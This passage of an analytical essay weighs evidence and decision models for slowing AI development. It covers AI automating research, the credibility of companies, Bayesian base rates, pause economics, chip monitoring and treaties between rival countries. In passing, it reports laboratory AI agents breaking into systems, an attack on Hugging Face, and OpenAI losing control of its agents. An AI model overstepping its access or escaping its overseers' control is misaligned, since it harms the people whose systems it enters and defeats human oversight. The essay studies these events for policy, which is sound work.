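Anthropic also gave its agents a research problem about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

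Anthropic acknowledges that choosing what to work on remains the weak point. CRUX, a Princeton project, tested this more directly by giving agents open-ended research questions and having researchers who had unpublished work on those questions judge the resulting papers. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other essential parts of research, and the researchers rejected the papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the CRUX team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes the result harder to explain away.

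The evidence on OpenAI's models is similarly mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one of them carrying out the later stages of another's training from fairly vague instructions.

Anthropic argues that poor judgement need not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument has some merit, but the remaining human work still sets a limit. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times faster. That would be an enormous change, but not the runaway process that people fear most. A shortage of chips for running experiments could lower the limit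 further.

This evidence does little to distinguish a real danger from a false alarm. Obedient, useful tools would also write most of a software company's code, so that finding might be 95% likely if the danger is real and 75% likely if it is not (a ratio of about 1.3). The rejected papers might be 60% likely if the danger is real and 80% likely if it is not (a ratio of 0.75). Together, the two findings roughly cancel out.

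AI's share of the work matters more for timing, because the forecasters surveyed in mid-2026 thought rapid progress was much more dangerous than slow progress. It also makes Narayanan's exception to the comparison with electricity more likely to apply.

### Whether the companies can be believed

Most of the figures on how much AI research is done by AI come from Anthropic, and Karpf notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself. Burry's complaint that talk of dangerous power is good advertising therefore applies most strongly to these figures.

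Defenders of the companies reply that businesses rarely warn people about their own products. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing that smoking causes cancer, and DuPont dismissed the danger to ozone as unproven, whereas the heads of AI companies warn the public themselves. People usually trust a statement that hurts the speaker, but a warning about AI doesn't hurt the speaker in the same way. The cancer risk didn't help sell cigarettes, but a model that is good enough at hacking to be dangerous is probably also good at writing software, which helps sell it.

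Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says caused significant costs and delays. Axios reports that it also delayed Astra after the model reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests. Publicity seems an unlikely motive for all this. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and would have needed to repair its security whatever it believed about the distant future. A version of Astra was also available to the public by December.

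The companies have also fallen short of their earlier promises. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at the critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that this point had come and demanded a pause. The companies delayed some work but did not stop, as one would expect from people who are worried and also want to win.

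Karpf similarly thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to put off selling shares. He also doubts that outside evaluators could stay independent at a company that pays its own staff far more and might later hire them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before that company collapsed in a fraud scandal. This is a strong argument for inspectors backed by government powers.

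Marketing also doesn't explain the bleakest statements. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, estimates around a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, though he calls his numbers very approximate.

Sharp's criticism is that sincere people can still be wrong. He describes AI leaders as clever ideologues who have spent too long in San Francisco's echo chamber. He may underrate them, but many people join a company like Anthropic because they already fear AI. Agreement among a hundred of its employees that AI is dangerous is therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching that conclusion independently.

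Somebody who distrusts AI companies could disregard everything they report about themselves. That would remove most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, along with two of the year's most reassuring findings: OpenAI's hundredfold drop in break-ins and Astra's better behaviour in tests. Hugging Face's account of the attack and the British government's hacking tests would remain.

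## Weighing the record against new evidence in a decision

A record of past cases gives a starting estimate of danger. New findings about AI systems should change that estimate by an amount that probability theory determines. A government then has to compare the updated estimate with the losses a slowdown would cause, allow for what it might learn by waiting, and consider whether rivals would slow down too.

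### Updating a base rate

Let D be the claim that the danger from AI is real, and let E be a new piece of evidence, such as an attack by a laboratory's own agents. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility once people have seen E:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) ÷ P(E)

P(not D | E) = P(E | not D) × P(not D) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves a simple rule:

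odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of comparable cases involved a serious danger. The odds of danger are then 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. If the base rate is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

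Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that the evidence turns up for 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. It then turns up for 40 dangerous technologies and 190 others, so about 17% of the 230 technologies with the evidence are dangerous. Someone who ignores the evidence stays at 5%, while someone who ignores the record may wrongly conclude that the danger is 80% likely because the evidence turns up in 80% of dangerous cases.

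The rough likelihood ratios suggested for the AI findings of 2026 multiply to about 2.4, which would raise a base rate of 5% to 11%. Leaving out the hacking tests, which overlap with the attack on Hugging Face, lowers the product to 1.6 and the result to 8%.

### Averaging several classes

A decision-maker who can't choose between reference classes may average them, but there is more than one way to do this. Take three classes with base rates of 20%, 5% and 0.1%, and the same likelihood ratio of 4:

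| Starting point | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 20% | 50% |
| Second class | 5% | 17% |
| Third class | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary average of the three | 8.4% | 27% |
| Geometric average of the odds | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The ordinary average depends mostly on the highest figure, while the geometric average (the cube root of the three odds multiplied together) gives a very low figure much more influence. If the decision-maker thinks the three classes are equally likely to be the right one, the ordinary average is correct, and she should take it before applying the evidence. Averaging the three updated figures would give only 23%, because it ignores that alarming evidence also makes the high-risk class more likely to be the right one.

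### Evidence that would appear in any case

The calculation assumes that people would have been less likely to hear the alarming news if the danger weren't real, but often they would have heard it anyway. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 independent safety tests on a model, and each test has a 20% chance of an alarming result if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is not. An alarming result on one test chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 4. But if a journalist reports the worst of the 100 results, the chance that it is alarming is 99.4% for a safe model (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) and practically 100% for a dangerous one. The ratio is then about 1.006, so the headline should barely change a 5% estimate that the model is dangerous.

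A reader can recover much of the lost information by finding out how many tests the laboratory ran. In 100 tests, a safe model would be expected to produce five alarming results and a dangerous one 20. Likewise, if a company publishes only the tests that its model passes, those results are not evidence of safety.

### A threshold for slowing down

A probability alone doesn't settle what to do. The homeowner with suspect wiring compared her expected loss with the price of a check, and a government can do the same. It should slow AI down if

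p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe at the present pace, L is the loss, r is the share of the risk that the slowdown removes, and C is the cost of delay.

Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is an example of a moderate loss. Suppose the damage would be $500 billion, and a six-month slowdown would cut the chance of it from 10% to 7%. The slowdown would then save $15 billion on average. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a delay that reduced it by even 0.1% would cost over $100 billion and fail the test. Isolating AI agents better would pass easily if it reduced the risk by the same amount for $2 billion. People can also repair this kind of damage, compensate the victims and change the rules afterwards, so Hanson's preference for legal liability is reasonable here.

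None of those remedies is available after an irreversible loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of $85,000.

To apply this to a slowdown, suppose that one real danger in ten would end in the death of everyone. The estimate of 17% then becomes a 1.7% chance of extinction. If a one-year slowdown removes 30% of that chance, it is worth about $52,000 to each American. The costs might be as follows:

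- Everyone's income is 1% lower for 20 years than it would have been, which comes to $17,000 a head.
- About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If better AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay costs another $9,000 a head (0.0009 × $10 million).

The total is $26,000, so the slowdown is worthwhile. But if we start from a base rate of 1% instead of 5%, the chance of extinction is about 0.4%, the slowdown is worth only $12,000, and the government should not impose it. All the inputs except Jones's values and the death rate are invented, but the example shows that the choice of reference class can determine whether to impose a slowdown, even when everyone accepts the same new evidence.

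A slowdown is also only one way to reduce risk. Jones estimates how much a society should spend on safety if AI goes ahead. In most of his simulations, it should spend at least 1% of national output every year for a decade, even if people care nothing for future generations. The exceptions are cases where the danger is small and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of output during the covid pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If spending can reduce risk by as much as a slowdown would, without the delay, the case for a slowdown is weaker.

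### When the loss is enormous

Critics object that the rule stops working when the loss is large enough. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to an expected loss of a million lives. Any delay would then seem justified, almost regardless of the evidence.

One reply is to count only people who are alive now. The slowdown in the example above, which costs $26,000 per person and removes 30% of the risk, is then worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above about 0.9%. That threshold is low, but evidence could show whether the risk from AI is above it.

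Another reply is that the gains from AI may also be enormous. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculated the largest chance that a society should accept:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
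| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so people accept large risks for growth. At 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth adds little. Longer lives don't lose value this way, which is why the numbers in the last column are so much higher.

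Giving the distant future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, so very large stakes don't always favor caution. With risk aversion of 2 and an AI that makes people infinitely rich, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health. If AI halves the death rate, all later generations would live longer too, so the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

However, Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. Later generations would still get their longer lives after a delay of a few years. His high figures are therefore a much weaker argument against a pause than against a permanent ban. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while research can still reduce the risk.

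In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Counting only existing people, all of whom will die eventually, he finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But about 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so even if a successful AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay is still worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

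Large stakes also make it more important to know whether a slowdown would reduce the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two, because careless rivals take the lead. On average, the slowdown would then raise the risk by 0.2 points, and its expected harm would grow with the size of the potential loss.

### What waiting can teach

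The threshold rule treats the decision as final, but a government that waits may learn something and choose better. For example, a technology might have an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 20% chance of being unsafe and causing a permanent loss of 300. Adopting it at once yields 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300). If waiting a year reduces the gain to 90 but shows whether the technology is safe, the government can adopt it only if it is safe, which yields 72 on average (0.8 × 90). The option value of waiting is the difference, 52.

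If the year brings no new evidence, waiting only delays the outcome and is worth 18, slightly less than going ahead at once. If the chance of harm is only 2%, going ahead is worth 92, while waiting is worth 88 even if the year brings perfect knowledge. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the risk is serious and there is a real prospect of learning more about it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn whether a technology will cause a disaster simply because time passes, and that some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back. In their main example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds of one by about 0.95, so after 20 such years the probability is about 8%. In this model, industries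 should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm.

Their most surprising result is that a better technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when the long-run gains are very large, a short delay loses only a small part of them. The result holds when a disaster would cost an industry more than the technology produces there. When damages are smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

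Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a new technology too fast when others bear part of the damage. But their model covers how industries adopt a technology, and slower use of AI in hospitals or banks would not stop a laboratory from training a more dangerous AI system.

Their case for delay also depends on the assumption that people learn by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that regulators learn from real-world use. Under that assumption, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

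### Speed limits

"Technology Speed Limits", by Koh and Sanguanmoo, models a company that raises the level of a technology over time and can never lower it. The company can learn both by doing, which is risky because it may scale up something harmful before it finds out, and by waiting, which is safer but delays the benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures an outsized share of the gains or because others suffer much of the harm.

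They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. They prove two main results:

1. No other rule gives society a better guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately learns and however much it likes risk. If a company that likes risk still chooses to go slower than the limit, society gains from its caution, since going slowly keeps open the choice to stop.
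2. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule with that guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

The second result matters because companies may not take a rule seriously if they expect the government to abandon it.

The theorems show what kind of rule to use, but not how strict it should be. The limit allows full speed if that is the regulator's best plan given the evidence. The model also assumes that there is only one company, so nobody can overtake it while it waits, which is false for frontier AI. It further assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, which is doubtful.

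### Whether pauses teach anything

Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most knowledge about AI comes from using it, so people would learn little during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how much depends on whether he is right. In its model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, while safety research gradually reduces that danger and protects later development.

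Suppose existing systems add 0.2 percentage points of risk a month, development after the pause would add another 10 points, and research reduces both by about 5% a month. A 12-month pause then adds roughly 1.8 points of risk while it lasts and lowers the later risk by 4.5, for a net reduction of 2.7 points. If research achieves nothing, the same pause adds 2.4 points and doesn't lower the later risk. In this example, a pause of any length is worthwhile only if research reduces both risks by more than 2% a month.

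Nobody has measured that rate for AI. Hanson's premise is largely right, but a pause in training doesn't stop people from using and studying the models they already have. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in 2026, so there is plenty left to learn from existing systems. His objection is stronger for dangers that might appear only in more capable models.

The historical cases suggest that people learn something from a pause if they use it to run the right test. American officials failed to do this with leaded petrol. Before agreeing to pause AI, a government should therefore ask researchers which experiments they would run and how the results could change the decision.

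### Whether anyone lifts them

Hanson also objects that committees with the power to hold back a change until it seems safe have typically blocked it indefinitely, and that outside forces have had to end the delay. The DNA rules adopted after Asilomar are a clear counterexample, since the agency that imposed them also loosened them. The pause on leaded petrol ended too soon, after about a year, on a committee's advice.

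Other cases support Hanson. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that from the 1970s to the 2000s American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people a year. She lists the ban among many examples to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, so slowing AI would not be radical. Hanson could use the same list to show how long such delays last. Both are right, because a policy can be common and still do a lot of harm.

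Powerful groups pressed to end the two pauses that ended quickly. In one case biologists wanted to do the experiments, and in the other companies wanted to sell the fuel. AI companies would press at least as hard, so a pause on frontier AI may be more likely to end too early than to last forever. That could change if a government built a large agency whose staff and budget depended on the pause.

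Some supporters of restraint want to make it harder to resume development. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord said he preferred a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. A moratorium protects against resuming before anyone has solved the problem, but Hanson expects such an arrangement to last indefinitely.

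### The closing window

Waiting for better evidence is sensible only if governments can still act when it arrives. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

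His main concern is the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find in large data centres, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of a threefold to sixtyfold reduction each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 after five years at the slower rate (10,000 ÷ 3⁵), or three after two years at the faster rate. A government that relied on counting chips could have several years to act or hardly any, depending on the rate.

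Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, so a government may not know it has passed one until afterwards. He recommends acting early to preserve the option of restraint, by tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

His argument for these preparations is stronger than any he gives for stopping now. They would keep open the option of slowing down later while leaving most development untouched, so they could be worthwhile even if the probability of danger is fairly low. But he gives no probabilities for his 15 pathways, and people could say every year that the last chance to act is close.

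Hanson also finds the powers needed for a global pause frightening. Barnett's plan, for example, would put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring and restrict research into better methods, and it might require officials to interview researchers regularly about their work. A government that used such powers badly could do lasting harm too, so that risk should count against a slowdown.

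### Rivals who keep going

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan models a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress at first comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of those remain as the gap closes. A leading country can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead suggests, but not for years.

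Some domestic rules might make the world less safe. In Gan's example, a waiting period before companies use a new model for research, like the one Amodei proposes, lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does, because it slows the leader most at the end of the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

Agreements can avoid this if each side expects to catch a cheat in time. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for successful cheating and 1.0 for an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up racing. On average, cheating is no better than joint restraint if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

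However, the inspectors have less and less time to catch a cheat. Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a cheat who needs 12 months to catch up at the start needs only 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Catching cheats faster costs more, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost as much as the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but it couldn't start if monitoring were twice as expensive.

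Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and some of the conclusions depend heavily on his assumptions. In his main version, a joint pause of 24 months reduces the chance of a global catastrophe to 7%, but only because he assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the chance is 79%.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

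The project's forecasts also suggest that the mildest measures would do little. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout, and its six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are uncertain estimates from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, the training delay has little downside but would barely reduce risk, so its main value may be as practice or as a signal to others.

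### A procedure for using the record

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, set out a method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Combined with lessons from forecasting and the economic models, it gives a government five steps:

1. Write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people are merely presuming. Then list the likenesses and differences between it and each past case. This is Neustadt and May's main defence against a comparison that seems convincing only because it came to mind first. For CFCs and AI, the likenesses include a small number of producers, and the differences include the lack of a safe substitute for AI.
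2. Choose the reference classes, and how much weight each one gets, before looking at how the cases turned out. Flyvbjerg's procedure for building projects also begins with the choice of class. Freitas-Groff's classes gave extinction risks from 0.009% to 50%, so anyone who chooses afterwards can get almost any answer.
3. Estimate how likely each new finding would be if the danger were real and if it were not, including the chance that people would have heard about it either way. Run the threshold calculation with high and low figures. If the decision changes, find out which input is responsible and try to measure that one better.
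4. State in advance what evidence would change the decision, and by when. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked during the 1976 swine flu scare what new facts would lead officials to change course. For AI, a government might agree to tighten limits if outside testers find that models still break into other systems with their normal safeguards on, and to loosen them if repeated tests find that they don't.
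5. Set a public review date. The Asilomar organisers proposed yearly reviews, and Gan models the decisions that two countries make at a single public review date. Since the time available to catch a cheat shrinks during a pause, later reviews may need to come closer together. The rule should also say what happens if the reviewers can't agree. Restrictions could lapse unless officials renew them, which would meet Hanson's objection, or continue until officials lift them, as Ord would prefer. The better default depends on whether it would be harder to recover from resuming too early or from waiting too long.
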